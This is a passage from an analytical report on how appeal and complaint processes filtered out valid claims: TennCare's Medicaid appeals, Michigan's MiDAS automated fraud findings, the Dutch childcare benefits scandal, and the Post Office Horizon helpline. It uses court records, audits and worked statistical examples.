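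She had noticed the inconsistency that the defect produced. But on 1 August TennCare wrote to ask what mistake she believed it had made. It also asked whether the family had received the original request, a question she had already answered by phone. TennCare heard nothing by the deadline and closed both appeals at the end of the month. Her husband called on 30 August to say the letters had only just come. TennCare approved the children the following winter, after the Tennessee Justice Center had taken up the case. It backdated Jackson's coverage to September 2019, although he had been uninsured since losing coverage in July 2018 under the earlier renewal process.

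Sometimes a letter could lead people to believe that they had no case. In June 2023 TennCare told Patrick Guyton, a man with disabilities, that his income was over the monthly limit of $914. The letter suggested that he might get a hearing if his income was below that figure. His income was above it, but $914 was the limit for the wrong category, and he qualified under two others with higher limits. Anyone who checked his income against the letter would have found nothing to dispute. His mother appealed anyway, and within five weeks TennCare agreed that it had made a mistake.

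TennCare had earlier closed her appeal about his Medicare premiums for lack of a valid factual dispute. She had not replied to the letter asking for more facts because she had just faxed proof of his eligibility and written the details on a questionnaire, as the call centre had told her to. The agency already had the evidence, so TEDS alone cannot explain the closure.

### Letters that never arrived

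A similar circle affected people who missed a deadline because they had not received a letter. TennCare's written definition of good cause seems to cover them, but its unwritten policy was that a claim of non-receipt was not enough. It excused the delay only if its own records supported the claim, for example by showing returned mail or a recent change of address, or if the person could give some further explanation of how the letter went astray. (Michigan's unemployment agency, in the next section, sent notices to online accounts that people no longer used.)

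The trouble with this policy is that a wrong address in the file can cause a missed deadline without leaving any sign of the error in the file. When Elijah Love was born in 2019, the hospital portal sent TennCare both a mailing address and a home address, but TEDS saved only the home address. TennCare posted a letter there that gave the wrong start date for his coverage. His mother appealed in January 2020, when she owed the paediatrician more than $2,600. A week later TennCare closed the appeal as late. She had not alleged that the address was wrong, but she may have had no reason to suspect it. Her lawyers raised the matter in February, and TennCare found the computer error within days.

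DiJuana Davis fared better because her appeal alleged that TennCare's notices had gone to the wrong address. TennCare had merged her family's record with that of another family with the same case number and misdirected their mail. When she and her five children lost coverage in August 2019, a call centre worker wrongly told her that she could only apply again. She appealed a few days later. TennCare reviewed her claim for good cause, discovered its error and restored coverage in October. By then she had missed an operation that TennCare had already approved.

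Few people knew that good cause might excuse a late appeal. TennCare deliberately left this exception out of its decision letters because it feared that people would put off appealing, though Crenshaw found no persuasive evidence for this fear. TennCare first mentioned the exception in the letter that closed a late appeal, and that letter described only illness, disability, bereavement and similar misfortunes. TennCare also trained call centre staff to suggest a new application to callers who had missed the deadline, which diverted some complaints before they became appeals. After the lawsuit began, it added a question about trouble with notices to the phone script.

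The state argued that it treated late appellants generously. An earlier ruling in the case, the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee's *A.M.C. v. Smith*, quotes its claim to be "open to good cause requests". Between April and early December 2023, the Legal Review Unit approved about 95 percent of the requests that reached it, but it received only those in which other staff had already seen a possible excuse. If 1,000 late appellants had good reasons, staff spotted 100 of them, and lawyers approved 95, the approval rate would be 95 percent even though 905 people with good reasons got nothing. The ruling does not give the actual number of people stopped at the earlier stage.

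### How many appeals ended without a hearing

The table shows the outcomes of on-time appeals about terminations and renewals that TennCare received between 19 March 2019 and 31 October 2022. The figures come from TennCare's deputy director for appeals.

| Outcome | Appeals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved in the appellant's favour without a hearing | 74,629 | 84.2% |
| Heard by an administrative judge | 6,706 | 7.6% |
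| Withdrawn | 1,502 | 1.7% |
| None of these | 5,767 | 6.5% |
| Total | 88,604 | 100% |

Of the 12,473 appeals that TennCare did not concede and the appellant did not withdraw, 5,767 (46 percent) never got a hearing and 6,706 did. The two counts cover the same period and the same kind of appeal, so they can fairly be compared. The US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee does not attribute all 5,767 to the valid factual dispute rule, though the rule is the obvious explanation.

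We also don't know how many of the 5,767 complaints were valid. If all of them were, and if every concession was to a valid complaint, the appeals process still detected at least 93 percent of the valid complaints that arrived on time. That counts in TennCare's favour and is a much better record than the library's in the first section. The Resolution Unit evidently corrected many cases, although some of the concessions may have gone to people who had only sent in missing papers.

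The 93 percent figure leaves out everyone whose appeal TennCare closed as late, and everyone who took the call centre's advice and applied again. It also describes the whole process, most of which took place before a lawyer applied the rule. There is no detection rate for the rule itself, and the ruling omits how many of the 6,706 people who had a hearing won. Appeals that depended on data missing from TEDS were probably the hardest for the Resolution Unit to recognise, so the rate for those may have been much lower. A federal pause on most terminations began in March 2020 and covered most of the period, so the figures may not represent a normal year.

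In 3,206 cases, appellants who got a hearing waited more than 90 days for it. About 800 people whose appeals ran past 90 days did not have their coverage continued.

Nobody at the trial had drawn a random sample of closed appeals. Crenshaw excluded the plaintiffs' expert on disability access, Peter Blanck, partly because he had not sampled case files and had relied on material the plaintiffs selected. The families who testified were not a random sample either, since they had all found lawyers. Their cases prove that TennCare closed valid appeals, but can't be used to estimate how often.

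### The state's defence and the court's answer

Federal rules entitle people to a hearing if they believe the agency has acted wrongly, except when the only issue is a law that requires an automatic change for some or all beneficiaries. TennCare argued that its rule merely applied this exception, screening out people who objected to the law itself but not those who said TennCare had misapplied it to them.

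The exception has a reasonable purpose. A hearing officer cannot change an income limit, so a hearing would achieve nothing for someone whose only complaint is that the limit is too low. But TennCare defined the exception broadly, by treating its ordinary eligibility requirements as the law that required an automatic change. Anyone it found ineligible could then appear to be objecting to the requirements.

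TennCare also relied on Rosen v. Goetz, a 2005 decision of the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind Tennessee's federal courts. Tennessee had decided to end an optional part of its Medicaid programme, and the court held that the state did not owe everyone affected a hearing on whether they qualified in some other way. The court distinguished challenges to a state's law or policy, which need no hearing, from challenges to the facts or to how the law applies to one person.

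Crenshaw held that TennCare had misread this decision and misdescribed its own practice. He cited a federal Medicaid manual on "spenddown", a method of calculating eligibility. A person who says the agency miscalculated raises an issue of fact or judgement, while a person who objects to using spenddown at all challenges policy. Turner's complaint was plainly of the first kind, since she did not ask for a different law, yet TennCare closed her appeals. Crenshaw therefore ruled that the rule, as TennCare enforced it, violated the Medicaid Act and the constitutional right to due process, and that TennCare was systematically failing to provide hearings.

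The state also defended TEDS, saying that the program was designed to test every eligibility category and that wrong results came from bad data, worker error or defects that did not prevent this testing. It pointed to its quality checks and audits. Crenshaw replied that TennCare could not separate itself from its computer or its staff. The distinction makes little difference to the appellant, because a program that tests every category against incomplete data will still reject people who qualify.

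Crenshaw approved of two kinds of filtering, which the plaintiffs had not contested. TennCare could skip the hearing when it had already decided in the appellant's favour or when the appellant had withdrawn the appeal. Neither practice depends on TennCare judging a complaint to be baseless.

The plaintiffs lost on six questions:

- They did not show that letters must explain why a person fails every one of the 40-odd categories. The ruling's opening summary lists this question among those they won, but its detailed reasoning rejects it.
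- They had asked whether TennCare lacked any system for accommodating disabled people, and Crenshaw found that it had one, "even if in name only".
- They did not prove that in-person help for disabled members was inadequate.
- Two challenges to the wording of the letters failed because the plaintiffs did not properly argue them. One concerned the request for reasons and facts, and the other an old sentence that offered a hearing only to people who thought TennCare had made "a mistake about a fact".
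- Their claim that TennCare had to provide hearings within 90 days failed because a temporary federal waiver was in force.

The plaintiffs won only in part on three more claims. Tennessee violated due process by leaving good cause out of the letters, by leaving out a 90-day period in which people could still send missing papers, and by refusing to excuse non-receipt. But the plaintiffs did not establish that any of these violated the Medicaid Act.

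### Since the ruling

The August 2024 ruling settled liability but not the remedy. According to the Tennessee Justice Center's *A.M.C. v. Smith, Middle District of Tennessee*, Crenshaw ordered the two sides into mediation and would hold a hearing on remedies if it failed. In September, at the state's unopposed request, he clarified that the ruling was not yet final. Under the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee's *Agreed Order Granting Motion to Alter or Amend the Judgment* (2024), the time to appeal would start only when he entered a final judgment, either after a successful mediation or after any proceedings that followed a failed one. It is unclear how the mediation ended or whether TennCare has since changed the valid factual dispute rule.

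## When a reply or a silence is scored as fraud: Michigan and the Netherlands

TennCare closed appeals when people could not say what its computer had got wrong. Michigan's unemployment agency went further and treated failure to answer a questionnaire as proof that a person had lied. Between October 2013 and August 2015, its computer system searched records for mismatches, sent questionnaires to the people concerned, scored their answers, and billed those it found guilty of fraud. In the Netherlands, the tax authority labelled parents who had to repay childcare benefit as grossly negligent or worse, then refused them help that other debtors could get. In both places, officials already regarded the people who complained as dishonest.

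### From a mismatch to a fraud finding

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) compared employers' reports about a claimant with what the claimant had told the agency. The two might disagree about wages or about why a job had ended, which mattered because someone who resigns usually can't claim benefits. Carmelita Colvin believed a cleaning company had laid her off in 2013, but her employer reported that she had quit. According to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*, a lawyer for claimants said the system automatically took the employer's side in such disputes. Colvin's employer testified in late 2019 and admitted relying on second-hand accounts from two other workers.

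A mismatch set off a fixed series of steps. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC and CSG Government*, from a case that five claimants brought, describes them in detail:

1. MiDAS sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. The claimant had 10 days to answer online or 14 days to answer on paper.
2. If no answer came in time, the agency's rules required a finding of intentional fraud. If the claimant did answer, certain choices led to the same finding, even when the claimant had said that any false information was unintentional.
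3. MiDAS sent notices of the finding, which the claimant had 30 days to appeal. They did not explain why the agency thought the claimant had acted intentionally, or mention that a good reason could excuse a late appeal.
4. If the claimant did not appeal, MiDAS demanded the benefits back with interest and a penalty. It then had the claimant's tax refunds seized, and if these did not cover the debt, the agency took part of the claimant's wages.

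The penalty was twice the amount for overpayments under $500 and four times the amount otherwise. Patti Jo Cahoo, who did not answer a questionnaire, received a demand for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty.

The software company FAST Enterprises built MiDAS, and the consultancy CSG Government Solutions managed the project, but the agency wrote the rules, which it called logic trees. Staff could carry out any step except generating the questionnaire. The agency's records mark automatic steps with the word "batch". In Kristen Mendyk's case, an employee opened the file, and the program then moved it from pending to closed within seconds, late in the evening. In Michelle Davison's case, employees' names appear beside almost every step. But staff used the same logic trees as the program, so a claimant who did not reply would get the same result from either.

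### Wages spread over weeks

Claimants reported their earnings by week, while the agency often had only a quarterly total from the employer. To compare the two, it divided the total by the 13 weeks in a quarter. Kevin Grifka earned $9,407.13 in early 2015 before he lost his job at the start of February. The agency later claimed that he had earned $723.62 in every week of the quarter, including the weeks when he was out of work.

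The agency similarly decided that Khadija Cole had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks in 2014, and that it had overpaid her $362 each week. It demanded that she repay $4,706 in benefits and pay a penalty of $18,824. CSG had recommended averaging earnings across weeks in this way only when the employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible information about earnings.

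Averaging can make accurate reports look fraudulent even when the person works every week. Suppose a part-time worker earns $300 one week and $100 the next, and reports both amounts accurately. The employer pays the $400 in one paycheck and gives the agency no weekly breakdown. If the agency spreads the $400 evenly, it will assume the worker earned $200 each week, and the second week's report will look $100 too low. If each extra dollar of pay reduces the benefit by 50 cents, the agency will conclude that it overpaid the worker by $50 that week. By the same reasoning, it underpaid the worker by $50 the week before, but an agency that looks only for overpayments will ignore this.

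After nine such fortnights, the supposed overpayment is $450 and the penalty is $900. A tenth raises the overpayment to $500 and the penalty to $2,000. If the worker, whose reports were correct to the dollar, then misses the questionnaire, the agency will demand $2,500 plus interest.

### Silence as an admission

The agency's new questionnaire made it harder to offer an innocent explanation. CSG had advised the agency to overcome its staff's reluctance to find fraud and to offer fewer answers that led to a finding of no fraud, such as one that blamed a mistake. It had also advised explaining the accusation clearly and having an examiner review each recommended decision. But the new form gave no facts about the accusation and, unlike the old one, did not warn that failing to reply would lead to a finding of fraud.

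Many people probably never saw the questionnaire. Claimants who had chosen electronic letters received a generic email telling them to check an online account, sometimes long after their benefits had ended. MiDAS also examined claims from as far back as 2007, and some claimants had since moved. Davison believed she had moved from the address on her file before the agency wrote to her in October 2014. The post office returned a notice in November, and in December she gave the agency a new address by phone, but the agency never resent the questionnaire. She said she learned of the finding when the government seized her tax refund. She won a late appeal in May 2017.

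Some claimants' accounts are open to doubt. In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan notes that someone checked Cahoo's online account 22 times between the first questionnaire and the fraud finding. She admitted deleting the agency's emails and not reading its letters because she no longer wanted benefits. Ignoring the messages may have been careless, but it is weak evidence that she lied about leaving her job.

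Silence is evidence of guilt only if guilty people are more likely than innocent ones to stay silent. Suppose the agency questions 1,000 people, of whom 100 committed fraud, and 70 percent of both groups never see the questionnaire. Of those who see it, 90 percent of the innocent people and 50 percent of the guilty ones reply. Then 657 innocent people and 85 guilty ones stay silent. Innocent people make up 90 percent of everyone questioned and 89 percent of those who stay silent, so silence is almost no evidence of fraud. Even if everyone saw the questionnaire, 90 innocent people and 50 guilty ones would stay silent, and the agency would be wrong in nearly two thirds of the cases where it treated silence as fraud.

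Some people replied and were still found to have committed fraud. Nathan Gazza of Marquette faxed his form to the agency, which stored it in a document system that MiDAS could not read. A judge reversed the fraud finding against him in January 2015. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprint of a Detroit Free Press investigation, describes this and other cases in which claimants had sent the agency information that MiDAS did not consider.

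Wrong addresses had cost people their appeals at TennCare too. In Michigan they did further harm, because the agency took silence as confirmation of its suspicion, so misdirected letters led to more findings of fraud.

### How many findings were wrong

The state first reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had made without human involvement and found 93 percent of them wrong, a result that became public in December 2016 (Associated Press, 2017). It then extended the review to all unappealed findings from this period that carried a penalty. *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*, from the small-business association SBAM, gives the final counts.

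| Findings | Number | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Automated | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% |

If the first 22,427 findings are among the 40,195, about 75 percent of the other automated findings were wrong.

Later accounts often confuse these figures. The 93 percent error rate applies only to the first 22,427 findings, and the 40,195 are findings, not people. Yet Gilman (2026) writes in *Code and Consequences* that MiDAS accused more than 40,000 people and that an audit found 93 percent of the accusations wrong. The full review covered 49,910 people, some with several findings against them. If the 43,928 reversals were spread evenly, they affected about 35,000 people.

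The state auditors' figures cover people who did appeal. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that judges upheld the agency's fraud findings only 8 percent of the time. An official might have explained this by supposing that innocent people appealed while guilty ones kept quiet. The state's review tested that idea by examining the cases of those who had kept quiet, and about 70 percent of the findings against them did not stand. Few organisations ever check so many decisions that nobody successfully challenged. (American states also routinely sample denied unemployment claims, as a later section explains.)

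A reversal does not prove that a claimant was honest. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2021) summarises planned testimony from Clayton Tierney, who led the MiDAS project for the agency. He was expected to say that the reversal rate of above 90 percent was misleading because the review applied different rules. This is a fair warning, but the original rules had required no real evidence of intent. Both Cole and Mendyk later admitted fraud in settlements during their bankruptcies. In return, the state agreed to accept about a third of what they owed, so their admissions are hard to interpret.

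Staff involvement did not remove the shared error. By May 2017 the state had reviewed 14,454 of the findings made with some staff involvement and reversed 6,872 of them. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives averaged quarterly wages as a reason for 72 percent of those reversals. An employee who checked a claimant's weekly reports against averaged wages would find the same mismatch as MiDAS.

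### How the fault came to light

The agency received warnings from the start. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer and former director who ran its policy unit, testified that he had advised against the logic trees for fraud because he wanted findings to rest on substantial evidence. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* records that nobody acted on this advice, though it is unclear which of two directors received it. Geskey later drafted the agency's letter defending automated decisions.

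Judges who heard appeals identified specific faults within months. In April 2014 Winston Wheaton threw out a fraud finding against Robert Kester, a landscaping worker who had accurately reported quitting his job, and blamed a "glitch" in MiDAS. In July Nancy Bondar wrote that another fraud notice was issued because the system could not read the information it had received. Marten Garn said the evidence "would be laughable, were it not such a serious matter" in a case where the agency had accused a man of fraud for failing to register for work, which could only have hurt his claim.

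Lawyers saw the pattern because they had many clients. Steve Gray, who ran a legal clinic for unemployed people at the University of Michigan, told Michigan Public in August 2015 that judges had dismissed almost every case he had seen reach a hearing (*Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess*). The agency often conceded at the hearing that it had no evidence. Gray and a colleague reported their concerns to the US Department of Labor, and the Sugar Law Center, a legal charity in Detroit, sued with others that year. Local television and newspapers followed individual cases.

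Sharon Moffet-Massey, the agency's director, turned off automated fraud decisions in August 2015, after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. The following month a Labor Department official warned her that an automated system was not allowed to make these decisions and that claimants must have a chance to rebut the allegations first. She replied that her staff had found no such limit in the rules. The department formally found a violation in November. In 2016 state auditors criticised the system. They also criticised the agency for failing to tell people properly why it had accused them, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

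This did not help people who had missed their deadline to appeal. Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, pressed the state to reopen their cases and said it could lose $100 million in federal funding if it refused. WDET's *Feds say Michigan Must Reopen Unemployment Fraud Cases* reports that an agency spokesperson answered that state law barred it from re-examining cases more than a year old. If the state had kept to that position, it would have learned only about the people who appealed. It agreed to the wider review in early 2017, when it settled the Sugar Law Center's lawsuit.

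The agency had no estimate of how many people who had not responded were innocent until it examined their cases. Its losses at hearings gave it a strong reason to examine them more than a year before it stopped the automated decisions, but it was unwilling to do so.

### Repayment and what remains

In August 2017 the state announced that it was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). That year legislators also improved the notices and reduced the maximum penalty from 400 to 100 percent. State law now forbids the agency from finding fraud solely because a computer has identified a discrepancy.

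The refunds did not cover lost homes, ruined credit or bankruptcies. Colvin missed out on a job with a county sheriff's office in 2017 because of the charge against her, which a judge did not dismiss until early 2020. In January 2024 a state court approved a further $20 million for about 3,000 people, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. Cahoo and her fellow plaintiffs lost their case against the agency's supervisors in 2023, when the federal appeals court ruled that they had not shown a breach of clearly established law, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

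Some people may still be paying. Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* reported in 2024 that the agency was still taking some people's wages. It also still treated findings as final when people had not appealed within 30 days, even if they had never received the notice. MiDAS was still running in December 2023, with staff making the fraud decisions. The agency had hired Deloitte, which built Tennessee's TEDS, to replace MiDAS and planned to have the new system working by 2025.

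### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government pays childcare benefit in advance, using parents' estimates of their income and childcare costs, and settles the final amount later. Parents must pay part of the cost themselves. For years, if they could not prove they had paid their full share, the tax authority often demanded the entire benefit back, even when only a small part of their contribution was missing. A family could owe tens of thousands of euros.

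From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning risk model that scored applications and sent those with the highest scores to staff for checking. The model influenced whom officials investigated, but it did not determine that anyone had committed fraud. The Dutch data protection authority reported in 2020 that one of the model's indicators had been whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen, and found this unlawful and discriminatory. It fined the tax authority €2.75 million the following year.

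Investigations also began without the model. A separate team of officials looked for fraud by childcare agencies, and the authority stopped payments to whole groups of the agencies' clients. Parents who had done nothing wrong could lose their benefit because they used an agency that officials distrusted.

Parents who owed money and were labelled "intent or gross negligence" could not ask for a repayment plan based on what they could afford, as other debtors could, or settle their debts through an agreed restructuring. Officials often applied the label without examining what the parent had intended, and sometimes relied largely on the size of the debt. When the authority later reviewed the labels, it concluded that more than nine in ten of those it examined were unjustified.

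A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials in 2020 and published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, that December. It described parents who waited a very long time for decisions on their objections and could not find out which documents they had supposedly failed to provide. The authority also gave courts incomplete files, so a judge might see only part of the evidence. The government resigned in January 2021.

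As early as 2017, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised that it had treated one group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow this advice. A second parliamentary inquiry examined fraud policy more widely. Its 2024 report, *Blind to People and the Law*, blamed the government, parliament and the courts, and warned that a similar scandal could happen again.

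### How an accusation changes the evidence

Both authorities interpreted the same facts differently once they suspected fraud. A missing receipt may mean that a parent never paid or that the parent lost it, and an unanswered questionnaire may mean that a claimant is hiding something or has moved house. Officials who assume dishonesty will choose the first explanation in each case, then treat it as further evidence of dishonesty. Argyris saw the same pattern in the executives who took a manager's every defence as proof of their diagnosis.

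The two systems accused people of fraud at different points. In Michigan, the rules turned an answer or a silence directly into a fraud finding. In the Netherlands, the fraud label usually followed a demand for repayment and determined how harshly the authority would collect it. A labelled parent could still object to the debt, but had no affordable repayment plan in the meantime, perhaps for years. Australia's Robodebt scheme, covered in the next section, also left people to disprove debts that the government had calculated from averaged income.

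### Harsh laws and too few staff

Perhaps the filters mattered less than the laws and budgets around them. Michigan's 400 percent penalty was the highest in the country. Charette reports in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* that the agency had planned to cut more than 400 jobs, about a third of its staff, when it introduced MiDAS. State auditors found that about 90 percent of more than 260,000 calls to the agency in one month of 2014 went unanswered. The agency had a financial reason not to check its fraud findings closely, since its fund from penalties and interest grew from about $3 million to more than $69 million in little more than a year.

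The penalty explains the size of the bills more than it explains the number of false findings. At the later maximum of 100 percent, Cahoo would have owed $14,190 instead of $35,475, but the agency would still have found her guilty for not replying. Understaffing made mistakes harder to correct. Brian Russell, an electrician, discovered the accusation against him only after the state took $11,000 from his tax refund. He called the agency repeatedly, and when he finally reached someone, he learned he had missed the deadline to appeal.

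The state's review reversed 85 percent of the automated findings and 44 percent of those involving staff. The same penalties applied to both groups, so the difference suggests that automation made the problem worse, although staff may have handled different kinds of cases. The 44 percent reversal rate also shows that adding staff would not have been enough while they applied the same rules to the same averaged wages. FAST argued in court that the agency had treated missing replies as fraud before the company became involved. If so, MiDAS allowed the agency to apply an existing rule to many more people.

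Fraud penalties later fell sharply. In 2018 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency opened 4,506 investigations into unreported pay or work and imposed $36,756 in penalties, according to its *Performance Audit Fraud and Investigation Activities* (2023). Cahoo's penalty alone had been $28,380. The law and other things had changed by then, so the drop cannot be credited to human review alone.

In the Netherlands, the harshness of the law explains more of the harm. Having to repay a full year's benefit could ruin a family even without a fraud label, and removing the label would have given parents more time to repay a debt that was often unjust. Better handling of objections would have helped parents whose documents the authority had lost or ignored. But it would have done little for those who really had missed a small payment, because until October 2019 the highest administrative court for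 benefit cases accepted that they had to repay everything.

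## When each complaint is closed as a separate case: the Post Office and Robodebt

Judges in Michigan noticed MiDAS's faults because similar appeals kept coming before them. An organisation that spreads similar complaints among many people and closes each one separately can answer them all without anyone noticing a common cause. Britain's Post Office took hundreds of thousands of calls a year from its branches, some about losses that existed only in its accounting system. In Australia, a tribunal ruled in hundreds of cases that the government had not properly proved a benefit debt, but the government kept calculating other people's debts the same way.

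### Horizon and the unexplained shortfall

In 1999 the Post Office began to install Horizon, a till and accounting system built by ICL, a British subsidiary of Fujitsu, in its branches. Most branches are run by sub-postmasters, who are self-employed and work under contract. They entered each sale, withdrawal and cash delivery into Horizon, which calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. At the end of each week, and later each month, they counted what they held. If the count was less than Horizon's figure, the branch had a shortfall.

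People decided how to interpret the shortfalls that Horizon reported. The contract made sub-postmasters liable for losses they caused through carelessness or error, but in practice the Post Office expected them to cover any shortfall they could not explain, and it dismissed, sued or prosecuted many of them. British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's data, and thousands of others paid with their own money. Horizon had no function for disputing a figure, so sub-postmasters had to do it by telephone.

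### The path of a call

The Post Office ran a business helpline for questions about products and accounts, while Fujitsu ran a separate desk for technical faults. *First Witness Statement of Alan Staves* (Staves, 2023) describes his work on the business helpline from January 2000. When a caller's accounts did not balance, Staves asked how large the difference was, then what the caller might have done or failed to do to cause it. The caller printed a log of the last 42 days' transactions and read it aloud while they both looked for a mistake.

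This often worked, because sub-postmasters did make mistakes. Staves remembers four or five calls a day about slips such as a branch entering a customer's withdrawal as a deposit. But the log came from Horizon, so if Horizon had recorded a cash delivery twice, the log would show two deliveries and the adviser would naturally conclude that the caller had entered it twice.

Advisers also had little time. In 2005 the target for a first-line call was about 180 seconds, and Staves, who had more experience, had only 168. Calls about balancing usually took longer, so an adviser who spent fifteen minutes on one had to make up the time on others. Advisers had to enter something in the resolution box before they could close a call. Staves estimates that he handled 80 to 90 percent of his calls successfully without passing them to a colleague, but he recalls no standard way for callers to say whether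 they agreed.

At first, the helpline's software prompted advisers to pass balancing problems to Fujitsu's desk. Fujitsu's staff often passed them back unsolved because they did not know how the counters worked. Staves recalls that after about a year the software stopped recommending the transfer and suggested solutions instead. This spared callers some delay, but fewer shortfalls then reached Fujitsu, the company that could examine the program.

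Calls that did reach Fujitsu went through a second filter. In a draft account of the two desks, written after August 2015, the Post Office explains that Fujitsu put each call into one of four classes: advice and guidance, out of scope, quality issue, or incident. Fujitsu sent the first three back to the business helpline and put only incidents through its own process for resolving faults, which could reach its specialist engineers. Someone therefore had to recognise a sub-postmaster's unexplained shortfall as a technical fault before anyone would look for one.

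Even then, the engineers might look at one branch and find nothing. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, says he called 91 times about shortfalls that began in early 2004. A Fujitsu engineer examined the branch's data and saw no sign of a system problem. The Post Office sued him, and in 2007 a judge ordered him to pay about £25,000 for the shortfall and £321,000 in costs, which bankrupted him.

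### What the codes left out

Fujitsu's desk gave every call a code for its cause and another for its solution. *Call Enquiry Matrix and Incident Prioritisation* (Epifano, 2007) lists the codes for nine types of call, and a companion document covers the general ones. One cause code reads "No fault found/ User error". It applied to trouble with a branch's backup network connection, so it does not show how the desk coded shortfalls. A technician who could not find a fault used the same code as one who had established that the caller was to blame, so nobody could later tell from the code how many of these calls were user errors. A careful technician could have chosen a separate code for an undetermined fault.

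Another of the nine types was "Inappropriate Helpdesk", for calls that the desk thought should have gone elsewhere. The possible causes included "Business issue" and "Training/advice required". For both, the only solutions were to refer or transfer the caller to the business helpline. A shortfall that Fujitsu's staff regarded as an accounting matter would fit this category well. It would then appear in the desk's figures as a misdirected call rather than a possible fault in Horizon.

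The business helpline kept a fuller record, but it often left out the advice given. Advisers relied on a database called the Knowledge Base, which covered about 6,000 types of problem. When an adviser used it, the log listed the solution only as "KB". The Post Office admits that it therefore could not always tell what advice a caller had received. It adds that if the advice had not worked, the log should show the same problem coming up again. But a sub-postmaster might have stopped calling because the advice was useless, or because paying the money seemed easier.

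A fault could affect many branches without any adviser noticing. The helpline received around 1,700 calls a day in 2012–13, about half a million a year. Suppose a bug causes one shortfall in each of 200 branches during the year, and all 200 call. Those calls make up 0.04 percent of the total, and if the helpline has 100 advisers, as it did after 2005, each takes about two of them. The software also prompted advisers to sort calls by product and procedure, so they could file some calls about the same bug under cash deliveries and others under balancing.

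The Post Office later tried to find patterns by contacting branches that called unusually often and developing a system to analyse the causes of calls. Contacting frequent callers would miss the 200 branches in the example, since each called only once. The Post Office also treated frequent calls mainly as a sign that a branch needed training or support. Advisers gained a tool that showed what a branch had done, according to its data, so they did not have to rely on the caller's account. This would have helped with typing errors, but it gave Horizon's data even more weight in a dispute.

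### From few complaints to proof of reliability

Many sub-postmasters told the public inquiry that helpline staff, auditors or investigators had assured them that nobody else had such problems. A helpline adviser who took two calls a year about such problems might have believed this. The assurance discouraged sub-postmasters from looking for others in the same position and persuaded some that they or their staff must be at fault.

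Managers drew a similar conclusion from the number of complaints. When about 150 people applied to a mediation scheme set up in 2013, the Post Office pointed out that some half a million people had used Horizon since its introduction. The applicants made up 0.03 percent of those users, but they included only people who knew about the scheme and thought it worth applying. In 2020, after sub-postmasters had won in court, about 2,400 people applied on time to a new scheme for those who had paid shortfalls.

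An expert for the Post Office made a more careful version of the argument in the High Court, reasoning that the known bugs had affected few of the branches' roughly three million monthly accounts, so a bug was very unlikely to explain any particular claimant's loss. The judge, Mr Justice Fraser, rejected the calculation. The calculation has the same weakness as testing a complaint filter on every decision a system makes. Suppose Horizon got 3,000 of the three million accounts wrong, each time creating an unexplained shortfall, and was right the other 99.9 percent of the time. If theft and human error caused another 6,000 unexplained shortfalls, Horizon would still have caused a third of the total.

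Investigators had several reasons not to pursue claims that Horizon was at fault. Former investigators told the inquiry that nobody had informed them of its faults, and they saw their job as finding out where the money had gone. Fujitsu held detailed audit data, but its contract limited how many times a year the Post Office could request it. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, it found that the Post Office had often not obtained this data and had treated shortfalls on Horizon as real losses.

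The helpline's failures could also create evidence of a crime. A sub-postmaster had to declare that the accounts balanced before the branch could start the next accounting period. Some who could not get a shortfall explained, and could not afford to pay it, declared cash they did not have. The Post Office said its lawyers had advised that a loss found by auditors, together with false entries over a period, was often enough to support a theft charge.

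Even the mediation scheme relied on the old categories of complaint. The Post Office automatically collected each applicant's calls to the business helpline. It collected calls to Fujitsu's desk only if the applicant had complained about equipment or other technical trouble, or sometimes if the helpline's log contained signs of it. If an applicant had reported only missing money, the Post Office might not collect the Fujitsu calls, and Fujitsu's records went back only seven years.

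Years earlier, the computer expert Jason Coyne had read one branch's technical calls together and reached a very different conclusion. Fujitsu's *Analysis of calls made by Vleveley Post Office* (2000), whose title misspells Cleveleys in Lancashire, counted that branch's calls to the technical desk over a year by volume and type. The Post Office later sued the branch's former sub-postmistress, Julie Wolstenholme, and Coyne examined the logs for the court. Of about 90 calls, he attributed 63 to system faults and only 13 to requests for guidance. The Post Office settled before trial and paid Wolstenholme, so no judge ruled on the findings, and Castleton's case went ahead soon afterwards.

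### The High Court judgment and what the Post Office knew

Coyne was the sub-postmasters' expert again in 2019, when 555 claimants took the Post Office to court. The two sides' experts agreed there was strong evidence that between 12 and 29 bugs had caused lasting errors in branch accounts. In December 2019 Fraser ruled that the original version of Horizon, in use until 2010, was "not remotely robust". Its replacement was better but still had many bugs. Fraser also found that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing, which the Post Office had denied.

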